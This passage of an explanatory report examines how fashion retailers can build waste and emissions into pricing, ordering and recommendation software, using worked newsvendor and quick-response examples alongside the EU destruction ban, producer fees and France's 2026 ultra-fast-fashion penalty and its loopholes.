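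Producers of natural fibers had a different complaint, that the index made polyester look better than wool or silk. The index covered a garment's impact only up to the finished material, so it left out how long people wear the garment and the plastic fibers it sheds in the wash. The EU rules cover the whole life of a garment, but some of the same people are involved. Cascale coordinates the Technical Secretariat, whose voting members pay to take part and include H&M, Inditex and Nike. The default lifetimes for clothes also come from Cascale's data. This is a good reason for independent researchers to check the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

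### From a footprint to a price

A retailer's software usually works in money, so the company needs a shadow price, a money value for a harm that nobody pays for. For carbon, the calculation is simple:

shadow cost = emissions in tonnes × price per tonne

The hard part is putting a price on the emissions. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from an extra tonne of CO2 at $120, $190 or $340, depending on how heavily it discounted future damage. At those values, the T-shirt's 8.8 kg would do about $1.10, $1.70 or $3.00 of damage. A company could use the price of an emissions permit instead, but that price depends on how many permits a government issues and may be well above or below the damage.

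A carbon price covers only one of the 16 harms. The French weights imply exchange rates between carbon and the other harms, with one kilogram of CO2-equivalent worth about 28 points. At that rate, the T-shirt's 1,324 points before the durability adjustment equal about 47 kg of CO2-equivalent, or $9 at the middle price. That is more than five times the cost of its carbon alone. Nobody designed the weights for this purpose, so the $9 shows mainly how much a carbon price may leave out.

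### Used clothing sent abroad and other gaps

Standard life-cycle assessments assume that used clothing ends in reuse, recycling, incineration or landfill. But people in countries such as Ghana and Kenya throw away a large share of the used clothing they import, often where there is no organized waste system. Poirier and Martin acknowledge that there are no data or methods for calculating the effects on people's health and on ecosystems. The French method therefore adds a fixed charge:

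exported-waste points = weight in kg × probability of becoming waste abroad × 5,000

A garment's points for dumping equal its weight in kilograms times the probability that it will be dumped, times 5,000. The probability is 12.1% for a garment that is at least half synthetic and 4.9% for any other, so a 170-gram shirt gets 103 points in the first case and 42 in the second. The figure of 5,000 points per kilogram dumped is a policy choice, equivalent to about 179 kg of CO2, but it is better than leaving dumping out of the objective, which treats its harm as zero.

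Microfibers are almost as hard to measure. The French method adds a penalty of up to 1,000 points per kilogram, depending on the material. Under the EU rules, microfibers are reported separately from the 16 harms, and the estimate covers only the fibers a garment sheds in the wash and their effect on sea life. The rules include no data on fibers shed in factories or during wear.

The French score also gives a weight of zero to the direct effects of toxic chemicals on people, including cancer. Neither method has a category for wages or factory safety. They also don't count the loss that worried Pigou, when a new style makes people get less enjoyment from the clothes they already own.

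### Ways to improve the score without reducing harm

Any of these numbers becomes a proxy objective once a company tries to improve it. For the range index, a brand reports the largest number of styles it offers on any one day of the year. A brand that sells 900 styles at a time and replaces them all every week launches 46,800 a year but still gets the top score for a narrow range.

The repair index uses the price before discounts. To the extent consumer law allows, a chain could therefore list a €15 T-shirt at €31, sell it at half price all year, and have it count as worth repairing.

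Small changes can also push a garment across a threshold. If a brand doesn't report how it ships a shirt made outside Europe and Turkey, the method assumes that all of the shirts are sent by air when *C* is below 1, but only a third when it is 1 or more. The €15 shirt from the chain with 7,000 styles has a coefficient of 0.993. Raising its price by 50 cents lifts the coefficient to 1.001, which removes two thirds of the assumed air freight. Similarly, reducing the polyester in a shirt from 50% to 49% removes 61 exported-waste points.

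The EU's laboratory tests are harder to cheat, because someone has to make a shirt that passes. But each test awards only 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. A program that chose fabrics to maximize the score at the lowest cost would choose ones that scored just above a threshold, even if they had weaknesses that the tests don't cover.

A company can reduce the harm per garment and still do more harm in total. At Shein, for example, emissions per order fell while total emissions rose. To account for total harm, an optimizer has to multiply the harm per garment by the number of garments the company makes.

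## Adding waste and emissions to the objective

A company that has estimated the harm its garments do can put that estimate into an optimizer as a price, as a limit or as a separate goal. Write *x* for the decision, such as an order quantity. With a penalty, the program chooses *x* to maximize

profit(*x*) − λ × harm(*x*)

where λ is the shadow price of one unit of harm. With a hard limit *L*, it maximizes

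profit(*x*), subject to harm(*x*) ≤ *L*

If the company keeps the goals separate, the program calculates a Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other. A manager then picks one of these options.

Researchers have long disagreed about how to include emissions in stock control models. *A sustainable inventory model considering a discontinuous transportation cost function* (Medina-Santana and Cárdenas-Barrón, 2020) reviews earlier work on the subject. Some researchers treat emissions as another cost because they consider that the most practical method, while others object to combining every aspect of sustainability into a single objective.

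### Charging the newsvendor

In the newsvendor example, a penalty makes the chain order less. Without one, the chain orders 1,237 units of a €30 style, expecting to sell 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300. A charge of €4 per leftover raises the loss on each leftover from €6 to €10, so the chain orders enough to meet demand 22/32, or 69%, of the time. Charging €4 on every garment made instead raises that loss by the same amount but also lowers the gain from each sale from €22 to €18, so the chain orders enough to meet demand 18/28, or 64%, of the time.

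| Charge | Order | Expected sales | Expected leftovers | Expected profit before the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,237 | 963 | 274 | €19,550 |
| €4 per leftover | 1,147 | 940 | 207 | €19,429 |
| €4 per garment made | 1,110 | 927 | 183 | €19,305 |

The charges cut leftovers by a quarter and a third, but total volume by only 7% and 10%. Even a charge of €11 per garment, more than the garment costs to make, would leave the order at about 918 garments. The calculation holds average demand fixed, and serving most customers is still profitable at €30.

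A charge could also affect volume in ways the model leaves out. Suppose the chain adds the €4 to its price and loses 1% of its customers for every 1% increase. Average demand then falls to about 867 and the order to about 994, so the reduction in the order nearly doubles. The chain would also drop some styles, such as the one from the earlier example that sells for €10, because a €4 charge on each garment would raise its cost to €12.

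The €4 charge works even if it exists only in the chain's software. The chain then makes 127 fewer garments of the €30 style and gives up €245 of expected profit. If each garment does €4 of harm, making fewer prevents about €510 of harm. If a government collected the charge, the order would be the same, but the chain would also pay about €4,440 in tax.

### Where limits and prices differ

A cap on leftovers can lead to the same order as a charge for each leftover. If the chain caps expected leftovers at 207 garments, it orders 1,147, just as it does with a charge of €4 per leftover. The cap therefore has an implied price of €4 per leftover.

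The charge and the cap lead to different orders when circumstances change. If the style could sell for €60, a chain with the €4 charge would order 1,297 garments and expect 322 leftovers. A chain with the cap would still order 1,147, and the implied price would rise to almost €18 per leftover.

A penalty suits harm that adds up steadily, such as carbon emissions, because it makes sense to cut these most where cutting is cheapest. It fails if the price is too low, and it never guarantees that the total will stay below a given level. A limit suits a threshold that the company must not cross, such as the amount of dye effluent a treatment plant can handle. But a limit gives the company no reason to do better than it requires, and a badly chosen one may have no effect or cost far more than the harm it prevents.

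In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for limits over penalties whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because a penalty can miss the best permitted option. Suppose a chain has to choose one of three suppliers for a shirt.

| Supplier | Profit per shirt | Units of harm per shirt |
|---|---|---|
| A | €10 | 10 |
| B | €4 | 5 |
| C | €2 | 2 |

If the chain may do at most 5 units of harm per shirt, B is the best choice. But no penalty leads to B. Below €1 per unit of harm, A has the highest score, and above €1, C does. (If the chain can split its order, the problem goes away. Buying three eighths of the shirts from A and the rest from C also averages 5 units of harm and earns €5 a shirt.)

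Penalties are also hard to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights, the largest about a million times the smallest, and none came within a percentage point of the target. Of the weights that met the requirement, the closest to the target reached 74% accuracy. They then used a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight while the model breaks the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. It hit the target at 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy. In the newsvendor example, this method would start with no charge, which leaves 274 items unsold against a limit of 207, and raise the charge until it reached €4.

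Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. They also say that penalties suit softer preferences, and that a program that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. The last problem matters in fashion because next season's demand may be very different from last season's.

### Letting a manager choose from the front

A Pareto front does not require a price or limit in advance. The table shows four points on the front for the €30 style. The last column gives the profit lost per leftover avoided, compared with the row above.

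| Order | Expected leftovers | Expected profit | Cost per leftover avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,237 | 274 | €19,550 | |
| 1,147 | 207 | €19,429 | €1.80 |
| 1,060 | 152 | €19,061 | €6.70 |
| 1,000 | 120 | €18,649 | €12.80 |

Small cuts below the most profitable order hardly reduce profit. An order of 1,300 isn't on the Pareto front, because it would leave more unsold stock and earn less profit than an order of 1,237.

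This approach suits a company whose managers disagree about what value to put on harm, because they can see how much each reduction in harm would cost before they debate whether to make it. They still have to choose one of the options on the Pareto front, and there can be thousands. *Green Inventory Management* (2025) compares 251,001 combinations of two lot sizes by inventory cost and greenhouse-gas emissions. Removing every combination that another one beats still leaves 11,320.

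Programs that learn by trial and error can also be given separate goals. *MIRACL* (2026) describes a supply-chain system with separate rewards for profit, emissions and equal service to customers. Other systems merge the goals. One by Zhao and Lou, listed in *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Multi-Echelon Supply Chain Optimisation* (2025), combines cost, time and carbon in a single reward. Merging is simpler, but the engineer has to choose how much weight each goal gets before seeing the resulting trade-offs.

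### A waste limit for quick response

In the two-stage model of quick response, a firm that can postpone sewing may buy so much extra fabric that its total deadstock rises. Papavassilopoulos and colleagues add a limit, τ, on the waste-to-consumption ratio:

expected deadstock / expected sales ≤ τ

The fraction makes the problem non-convex, which means that standard software can't be sure of finding the best plan. Papavassilopoulos and colleagues prove that a simpler condition is equivalent. When the firm knows the odds of each level of demand, the reasoning is short. Every unit of fabric ends up in a garment that sells, in one that doesn't, or on the shelf, so deadstock equals fabric minus sales. Sales equal demand *D* or fabric *x*, whichever is smaller, because the firm can sew the rest of its fabric once it knows the demand. The limit therefore becomes

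*x* ≤ (1 + τ) × E[min(*D*, *x*)]

where E stands for the average over all levels of demand. Moving everything to one side gives the form they use:

E[max(*x* − (1 + τ)*D*, −τ*x*)] ≤ 0

For any given demand, the expression inside is the larger of two straight-line functions of *x*, so the condition is convex and ordinary software can handle it.

The limit no longer depends on how many garments the firm sews in advance. It restricts how much fabric the firm buys, but the firm can postpone as much sewing as it likes. The limit also counts an unsold dress as no worse than the uncut cloth for one, although sewing the dress took extra energy and labor.

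In practice, a firm doesn't know how likely each level of demand is. Papavassilopoulos and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold for a whole set of demand patterns, such as all those that closely resemble past sales. In simulations with only ten past observations, the resulting plans stayed below the limit when tested on new demand. A more cautious version, which used only the average and typical deviation of demand, produced the least waste under a limit of 0.2 but gave up a lot of profit.

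### Testing the "win-win" claim

Papavassilopoulos and colleagues say that a limit makes quick response a "win-win" for profit and the environment. They base this on a test in which demand follows a lopsided lognormal curve, fabric costs 1.5 times as much as sewing, and the price is six times the sewing cost. The table applies those proportions to a style that sells for €6 and has an average demand of 1,000, and it assumes that late sewing costs nothing extra.

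| | Fabric bought (in garments) | Expected sales | Expected deadstock | Ratio | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quick response | 968 | 774 | 194 | 0.25 | €2,225 |
| Quick response, no limit | 1,147 | 838 | 309 | 0.37 | €2,469 |
| Quick response, limit 0.3 | 1,046 | 805 | 241 | 0.30 | €2,454 |
| Quick response, limit 0.24 | 951 | 767 | 184 | 0.24 | €2,409 |

With a limit of 0.3, the firm keeps nearly all the extra profit from quick response but still wastes more than a firm without it. With a limit of 0.24, its profit is 8% higher than without quick response, its deadstock 5% lower and its fabric purchases 2% lower. The extra profit comes from not sewing garments that wouldn't have sold. It shrinks as late sewing becomes more expensive, and Papavassilopoulos and colleagues also find higher profits at 0.24 only when the extra cost is low.

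They also conclude that quick response beats having none for any limit. This is true of profit if both firms face the same limit, because a firm with quick response can always choose to sew everything in advance. But it doesn't mean a firm that adopts quick response will waste less than before.

The earlier example, in which demand was either 50 or 150 garments, shows the difference. Fabric costs €4 a garment, and sewing costs €8 in advance or €9 later. The firm can buy fabric for about 82 garments under a limit of 0.24.

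| Price | Quick response | Fabric bought (in garments) | Expected deadstock | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | No | 50 | 0 | €400 |
| €20 | Yes, limit 0.24 | 82 | 16 | €447 |
| €30 | No | 150 | 50 | €1,200 |
| €30 | Yes, limit 0.24 | 82 | 16 | €1,105 |
| €30 | Yes, limit 0.4 | 117 | 33 | €1,333 |

At €20, the firm earns more with quick response but creates waste where there was none. Only a limit of zero would prevent this, and it would also remove the extra profit. At €30, the firm was already wasting a third of its fabric. A limit of 0.24 cuts that waste by two thirds but lowers profit, while any limit between about 0.32 and 0.5 raises profit and reduces waste. Achieving both therefore requires a firm that was already wasteful and a limit suited to that firm.

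The limit doesn't restrain total volume either, since a firm can launch twice as many similar styles, each with a ratio of 0.24, and still comply.

### Sea or air under an emissions cap

Emissions from transport are easier to cap in absolute terms, since a company knows roughly how much it ships and by what route. Drent, Moradi and Arts (2022), in *Efficient Emission Reduction Through Dynamic Supply Mode Selection*, modeled a company that can ship each of 100 products by a slow or a fast route. One of their three product ranges is based on clothing sent from Vietnam to Europe by sea or air. They calculate emissions per garment as

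weight × (*a* + *b* × distance)

where *a* and *b* depend on the type of transport.

In each period, the company adds up its stock and the deliveries due soon. If the total is below a target, it orders the difference by air. It then counts everything on its way, including slow shipments, and orders enough by sea to reach a higher target. The program sets both targets for every product to minimize the cost of storage, late orders and transport, while keeping total emissions across all products under a cap.

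To solve this, the program starts with a few simple shipping plans for each product and finds the cheapest mix that meets the cap. That mix implies a price for emissions. The program uses this price to search for a better plan for each product separately, adds any it finds, and repeats until it finds no more. A company that already faced a carbon price could skip the cap and optimize each product separately.

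The simulations compared this flexible method with two simpler ones. Permanently choosing either sea or air for each product cost about 10–15% more when the company had to make roughly half of the possible emission cuts. Giving every product its own emissions cap made little difference for clothing. Air freight is dirtier and more expensive than sea freight, so the company already used it only when stock was about to run out. For industrial goods that could come by sea from China or by truck from Germany, the cleaner route cost more, and separate caps raised costs by more than 35%.

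A company may not need the full program to get most of the benefit. In the clothing range, 20% of the products accounted for 61% of the emission cuts. Drent and colleagues also ranked products by a simple ratio, the emissions saved by the cleaner route divided by the extra cost of the faster one. The top 20% on that list accounted for 59%.

The model assumes that customers wait when a product is out of stock and that leftover goods can be sold later. These assumptions fit plain socks better than a trend-led dress. Slower shipping would force a fashion chain to order earlier, when it knows less about demand, and the resulting unsold stock could offset some of the reduction in transport emissions. The model would not account for this because its cap covers only transport emissions.

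### Recommenders that count carbon

A shop can also add harm to its ranking score. Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026), in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, tested this on Amazon reviews of electronics, sports goods, and home and kitchen products. A standard recommender picked 100 candidates for each person, and a second program re-ranked them by

score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × carbon footprint

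with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. Vestrum and colleagues tried 25 values of λ and measured the average footprint of the top ten products. They also measured accuracy, which was higher the closer to the top a list placed a product that the person later reviewed.

If the shop accepted a 5% loss of accuracy, two of the three recommenders could typically cut the average footprint by 70–86%. The third, NeuMF, was the most accurate, but it cut the footprint of electronics recommendations by only 7.6%. For home and kitchen products, all three cut it by more than 80%.

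These reductions are probably much larger than a clothing shop could expect. Amazon doesn't publish footprints for most products, so a small language model estimated them from five similar products with known footprints. Half of its estimates for products with known footprints were off by more than 59 kg of CO2-equivalent, while the average T-shirt causes only 8.8 kg over its whole life. Errors for light products such as clothing may well be smaller, but it would still be hard to tell a low-emission T-shirt from a high-emission one with this method.

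A re-ranker can also lower the average by showing a different kind of product, such as socks to someone looking for a coat. A clothing shop would do better to compare coats with other coats, and to measure harm per wear.

*Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation* (Kalisvaart, Mansoury and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 5,605 recipes, for which the researchers could estimate emissions from the ingredients. Recommenders trained only for accuracy produced lists about as green as random ones, so they neither favored nor avoided high-emission recipes. When one recommender gave predicted ratings a weight of 0.6 and greenness a weight of 0.4, its greenness score rose by 72.6% and its accuracy fell by 2.7%.

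That trade-off looks better than it is. Most ratings in the data were five stars, so even random lists scored 0.86 for accuracy, compared with 0.95 for this recommender. The 2.7% drop removes more than a quarter of its advantage over random lists. The greenness score is also compressed, so the 72.6% rise does not mean that emissions fell by 72.6%.

Both experiments used past data, so they don't show what people would have bought from the greener lists. The usual measure also wouldn't show a rise in total volume. *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (2025) defines that measure as the average footprint per recommended item, which stays the same if shoppers buy twice as much.

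Unlike these weighted scores, a charge in money can show that the shop should leave a product out. In the earlier ranking example, for every 1,000 views, the fitted dress earned €250 and about 33 dresses were either kept by customers or destroyed by the shop. If the shop charges itself €8 for each of those 33, the fitted dress loses €17 and should not appear, while the loose dress still earns about €283. But if the list must always contain ten products, the shop will show ten, however harmful they are.

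*EnRoute* (2026) describes a fashion app whose first two versions suggested greener purchases. The third encourages people to restyle clothes they already own, because buying nothing is often the best way to shrink a wardrobe's footprint. For people who still want to buy, the app estimates a "Real Price" from the cost per wear, the carbon and water footprint, and the brand's labor conditions and transparency. A shop that earns its money from sales has little reason to give such advice, but an independent app can.

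### Who sets the weights

All of these systems need someone to choose λ, τ or the cap. In the models, the company chooses, and the people living near the dye works have no say. The company bears the cost of a strict setting while other people receive most of the benefit, so a manager whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to choose a low price or a loose limit.

Vestrum and colleagues see λ as an explicit policy lever that outsiders can inspect. But the number means little by itself, because the same λ had very different effects on different recommenders and product types. A shop could publish a λ that looks impressive but barely changes its rankings. Kalisvaart and colleagues also warn that such a weight is hard to set by hand.

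Another weakness of penalties, according to Ramirez and colleagues, is that lowering a penalty's weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a limit has gone from 200 tonnes to 300. A company that wants others to trust its system could therefore state a limit in tonnes or garments and publish the result, whichever method its software uses. It could also take its carbon price from an outside estimate of the damage instead of choosing its own.

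### When one firm acts alone

A chain that charges itself €4 per garment sells 36 fewer units of the €30 style, and some of the disappointed customers will go elsewhere. If all of them buy a similar garment from a rival that makes 1,237 garments for every 963 it sells, the rival makes about 46 more. The chain makes 127 fewer, so total production still falls by about 81, mainly because the chain has fewer leftovers.

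The result is worse if the chain also raises its price. At €34, it makes about 243 fewer garments and sells about 149 fewer, mostly because customers leave. If all the lost sales go to the same rival, the rival makes about 191 more garments, and total production falls by only about 52. A firm acting alone can therefore reduce its own unsold stock more reliably than the total volume of clothing produced.

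## Laws that charge producers for waste

A company that charges itself €4 a garment loses some customers to rivals that don't. A law can impose the same charge on every company. A profit-maximizing program then needs no new goal, because the charge is one of its costs, like the price of cotton. But the program responds only to the quantity the law charges for. The table shows what the main European laws of 2025 and 2026 change in a clothing company's calculation.

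| Law | Start | What changes for the company | Acts mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on destroying unsold clothes and shoes | July 19, 2026, for large companies | Getting rid of a leftover may cost more | Unsold stock |
| EU producer responsibility fees | National schemes due by 2028 | Each garment carries a waste fee that varies with its design | Design |
| French penalty on ultra-fast fashion | September 1, 2026 | Garments from some brands cost €0.50 to €12 more to sell | Total volume, range and repair |
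| EU duty on small parcels | July 1, 2026 | Each cheap item sent from abroad costs €3 more | Total volume, and where companies keep stock |

### The ban on destroying unsold clothes

Large companies in the EU may no longer destroy unsold clothes, accessories and footwear. Medium-sized companies have until 2030, and small ones are exempt. A company can sell its unsold stock at a discount or in another market, donate it, or repair it for reuse. According to the European Commission, a company may destroy items that are unsafe, damaged or counterfeit, or that charities have refused, but it should recycle them if possible. It must keep proof for five years and publish a yearly report on what it discarded. National authorities can impose fines.

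Under the newsvendor rule, the ban changes the order size only if it raises the loss on each leftover. A chain that already sells its leftovers to a clearance dealer doesn't need to change anything. Suppose instead that a brand shreds its leftovers at no cost to protect its image, and that sorting and donating them would cost €1 each. For the €30 style that costs €8 to make, the ban raises the loss per leftover from €8 to €9. The most profitable order falls from 1,187 garments to 1,166, and expected leftovers fall from 236 to 220.

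The ban therefore does little to stop the brand from making too much. It mainly changes what happens to the 220 leftovers, and donating them prevents new production only if the recipients would otherwise have bought something new. The exception for clothes that charities refuse also gives brands an incentive to make flimsy clothes, since charities are more likely to refuse those than good ones.

French law no longer gives producers a tax reduction for donating ultra-fast-fashion products. The reduction worked like a salvage value, which makes a larger order more profitable.

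### How a ban can increase fabric waste

The EU ban covers finished products, so a company can comply by keeping its surplus as fabric. Long and Gui analyzed both bans on destroying deadstock and subsidies for quick response and upcycling. They concluded that regional policies to reduce local deadstock could often have adverse effects globally.

In an example based on their model, a style sells for €20, its fabric costs €4, and sewing costs €8 in advance or €9 later. Demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. Setting up quick response costs €140 per style, but the company gains only about €137 from it, so it sews everything in advance. If a ban then makes the company spend €2 to get rid of each unsold garment, the gain from quick response rises to about €164, and the company adopts it.

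| Situation | Fabric bought (in garments) | Garments sold | Unsold garments | Unused fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, no quick response | 80 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| Ban, still no quick response | 73 | 60 | 13 | 0 |
| Ban leads to quick response | 127 | 87 | 1 | 40 |
| Quick response with a €1 subsidy per late-sewn garment | 133 | 89 | 0 | 44 |
| Quick response with a €2 charge per garment sold | 111 | 80 | 1 | 30 |

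If the company can't change how it produces, the ban reduces both waste and fabric purchases. If the company switches to quick response because of the ban, unsold garments almost disappear from its European warehouse, but the company buys 59% more fabric than before. Much of the added waste would sit with suppliers in Asia, where European authorities don't count it.

The subsidy makes waiting cheaper, so the company buys even more fabric. A subsidy for upcycling can also increase fabric purchases if the company receives part of it through a higher price for leftover cloth. Raising that price from €2 to €3 per garment's worth of cloth would raise the fabric order from 156 to 175. The charge on each garment sold is the only measure in the table that reduces fabric purchases by a company already using quick response.

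These costs are invented and assume a fabric that suits only one style. A company that can share fabric between styles would waste less. Regulators would need figures on unused fabric to find out which case is more common, but the ban doesn't require those figures.

### Fees for collecting and treating used clothes

Under extended producer responsibility, companies pay for collecting and treating their products once people throw them away. They usually pay a fee for each product to an organization that arranges the work, such as Refashion in France. Directive (EU) 2025/1892, which revised the EU's Waste Framework Directive in September 2025, extends this system to textiles in every member state. As adopted, it gives governments until 2028 to set up their schemes.

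A fee on every garment gives producers a reason, in principle, to make fewer garments, but a fee that covers only waste treatment is small. If collecting and sorting cost €500 a tonne, for example, the fee on a 170-gram T-shirt would be 8.5 cents. That is about a twentieth of the shirt's climate damage at the middle carbon price given earlier, so it would hardly change how many shirts a chain orders.

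Fees that vary with design can have more influence than fees that don't. If the fee is 5 cents lower for pure cotton than for a blend that is hard to recycle, a purchasing program that minimizes cost will pick pure cotton whenever its price before the fee is less than 5 cents above the blend's. But the program will respond the same way to a fee based on a badly designed criterion.

The directive also allows fees to be based on business practices. The final text of the French law, Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à réduire l’impact environnemental de l’industrie textile* (2026), cites the directive when it varies fees by how broad a company's range is, how often it launches products, and how much it encourages repair. Foreign sellers must appoint a representative in France who takes over their obligations. The law sets aside part of the fees for collection, reuse and recycling within France,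 but none for the countries that receive Europe's used clothing.

France may soon change its textile fees again. A draft order from the environment ministry (Ministère de la transition écologique) would replace the rulebook for these fees, including its current annex of durability criteria, in January 2027.

### The French penalty on ultra-fast fashion

France passed its anti-fast fashion law in June 2026 after more than two years of debate. According to FashionUnited's *France's anti-fast fashion law*, it was enacted as Law 2026-602 on July 8. The law defines ultra-fast fashion as practices that shorten the life of clothes by offering many new styles and giving people little incentive to repair their clothes.

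The penalty uses *D*, the durability coefficient from the French environmental score. *D* runs from 0.67 to 1.45 and weights the range and repair indices equally.

Producers pay the amount in the table for each garment with a *D* of 0.8 or less. The amounts come from a draft order, the Ministère de la transition écologique's *Arrêté modifiant l’arrêté du 23 novembre 2022* (2026). The final order of August 24 is identical to the draft, according to Raymond's *Un arrêté fixe le montant du malus environnemental fast-fashion* (2026).

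| Garment | 2026 and 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | From 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwear, socks | €0.50 | €1.00 | €1.50 | €2.00 |
| T-shirt, polo shirt | €2.00 | €2.50 | €3.00 | €3.50 |
| Skirt, swimsuit | €3.00 | €3.50 | €4.00 | €4.50 |
| Shirt, sweater | €6.00 | €6.75 | €7.50 | €8.25 |
| Dress, trousers | €7.00 | €7.75 | €8.50 | €9.25 |
| Jeans | €9.00 | €11.75 | €14.50 | €17.25 |
| Coat, jacket | €12.00 | €14.50 | €17.00 | €19.50 |

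A producer can ask to have the penalty capped at 50% of the garment's price before tax. For jeans that sell for €15 before tax, the cap reduces the penalty from €9 to €7.50.

The penalty can reduce total volume, mainly by raising prices. Suppose a €12 T-shirt costs €4 to make, its leftovers are worthless, and average demand is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300. If the brand absorbs the €2 penalty, its most profitable order falls by about 5%, from 1,129 to 1,076. If it adds the €2 to the price and loses 1% of its customers for every 1% increase, the order falls by about 17%, to 941. Some of the lost customers will buy a T-shirt from a chain that pays no penalty, so total production falls by less.

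Raymond asks whether the platforms will absorb the cost. Judging by its accounts, Shein probably couldn't do so everywhere. After it paid for products, fulfillment and marketing, only 7–8% of its 2025 revenue was left for everything else, including profit, while a €2 penalty is 25% of the price of an €8 T-shirt. But France is only one of Shein's markets, so the company could accept losses there for a while.

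Other parts of the law aim to reduce demand. From January 1, 2027, it bans advertising for ultra-fast fashion and allows fines of up to €100,000 for influencers who promote it. But the advertising ban generally doesn't apply to online services based in other EU countries, and Shein's European subsidiary is in Ireland. The government can extend the ban to such companies case by case under an EU procedure.

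The law was also incomplete when it took effect. In July, Entreprendre Service Public's *The « anti-fast-fashion » law imposes a new sales framework* (2026) reported that implementing decrees were still to come. One must set the number of styles and the repair criteria that define ultra-fast fashion. The advertising ban depends on that definition, but the penalty has its own formula and didn't depend on the decree.

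### Ways to avoid the penalty

The penalty applies only when the range and repair indices add up to a third or less. A brand that offers fewer than 10,000 styles at a time in a market segment therefore never pays the penalty, however cheap its clothes are and however often it replaces them.

Brands with more than 16,000 styles get a range index of zero, but they can still avoid the charge if their repair index is high enough. The chain with 20,000 styles and no repair service pays €2 on a €15 T-shirt, which has a *D* of about 0.798, but nothing if it prices the shirt at €15.50, which raises *D* to about 0.806. A pricing program would quickly find that this small increase removes the charge.

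A certified repair service makes the penalty even easier to avoid. The service alone brings a large company with a very wide range to exactly 0.8, which is still in the penalty zone, but any garment that costs more than an average repair then scores above the threshold. A T-shirt repair costs about €10 by the method's figures, so the company could sell €11 T-shirts in 20,000 styles or 2 million without paying the penalty. A repair service is beneficial if people use it, but few will pay €10 to mend an €11 T-shirt, and the company gets the higher score just for offering the service.

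A company could also divide its range among several brands. To account for this on online platforms, the test for ultra-fast fashion includes all new styles on the platform except those of brands that sell mainly elsewhere. The law also lets the fee organizations check the number of styles themselves by collecting data automatically from shopping sites, regardless of the sites' terms of use.

A sliding scale would remove the step at 0.8. Under the present rule, a brand with a *D* of 0.79 has a strong reason to improve slightly, while one at 0.81 or 0.70 may have little reason to improve at all.

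Bad publicity may affect brands that the penalty doesn't. Since October 1, 2026, third parties have been able to publish an estimated environmental score for a garment even if its maker hasn't, according to European Outdoor Group's *France publishes Eco Malus for textiles decree*. If the company later publishes its own score, third parties must use that one. The method uses unfavorable defaults when data is missing, so a company with good data has a reason to publish its own score.

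### Objections to the French law

Shein's spokesperson in France, Quentin Ruffat, says the penalties will hurt customers by raising prices, according to Reuters' *France targets Shein and Temu with fast fashion fines* (2026). The French government wants prices to rise if companies don't change. The office of the minister responsible, Mathieu Lefèvre, told Carenews that the aim is a clear price signal and that ideally nobody would pay the penalty (*Un malus financier s’applique désormais aux produits de l’ultra fast-fashion*, 2026). This doesn't address the effect on people with low incomes, who spend a larger share of their money on cheap clothes. The government could return the revenue to them, but the law sends it to the textile waste system.

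China's commerce ministry calls the law discriminatory and says it may violate the principles of the World Trade Organization. The French foreign ministry rejects the accusation, a source told Euronews (*Loi "anti fast-fashion"*, 2026). The formula doesn't mention nationality, but Raymond writes that its design spares French chains. European Outdoor Group reports that in tests the penalty applied to Shein, Temu and AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, but not to Decathlon, H&M or Zara. H&M is Swedish and Zara is Spanish, so the penalty spared some foreign companies too.

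Environmental groups object to the same line because they want the penalty to cover more of the fast-fashion industry, according to Carenews, which notes that H&M and the French discount chain Kiabi escape it. They have a point, because the harm from making a T-shirt doesn't depend on how many other styles the shop sells. A wide range may lead people to stop wearing the shirt sooner, but that link is unproven. The government's choice makes more sense as industrial policy. ADEME's *Un malus sur les articles de l’ultra fast-fashion* says that the penalty should reduce a competitive advantage that is based on very low prices and hurts French and European textile companies.

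A charge on emissions would be the same for equally polluting shirts, whoever sold them. The law requires the government to report by January 2027 on extending the EU's carbon border charge to textiles. That charge covers imports such as steel and cement. The average T-shirt causes about 8 kg of emissions before its first wash, so a price of €80 a tonne would add roughly 63 cents per shirt.

### Taxes and the quality of clothes

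In Long and Nasiry's *Sustainability in the Fast Fashion Industry*, disposal rules and production taxes reduce leftover stock but can worsen a company's total environmental impact by lowering the quality of its clothes. In their model, education that makes shoppers more sensitive to quality always helps the environment in the long run.

A simpler example shows one way a tax can lower quality. A shirt sells for €15 both before and after the tax. A basic version costs €5 to make and would sell 1,000 units, while a better version costs €6 and would sell 1,120.

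| Policy | Profit from the basic shirt | Profit from the better shirt | The company makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | €10,080 | 1,120 better shirts |
| €2 tax per shirt | €8,000 | €7,840 | 1,000 basic shirts |
| €2 tax, and shoppers notice quality more | €8,000 | €8,400 | 1,200 better shirts |

Better fabric pays for itself by attracting more buyers. The tax reduces the profit from each additional buyer, so the company stops paying for the fabric. Production falls by 11%, but if the basic shirt lasts 30 wears and the better one 45, total wears fall by about 40%. People would need 680 more basic shirts to make up the difference. In the last row, education raises sales of the better shirt to 1,200 without changing sales of the basic one, and the company goes back to the better fabric. It makes more shirts, but they provide 54,000 wears instead of 30,000.

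The French penalty could raise or lower garment quality. It cuts the margin on each garment, as the tax does here, and the formula doesn't reward stronger fabric. But a brand that raises its prices to improve its repair index may have to offer better clothes to keep its customers. The law also requires ultra-fast-fashion platforms to display messages about reuse, repair and the environmental impact of their products. This is a form of consumer education, but shoppers can't learn from a general message which of two shirts will last longer.

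### Duties on small parcels

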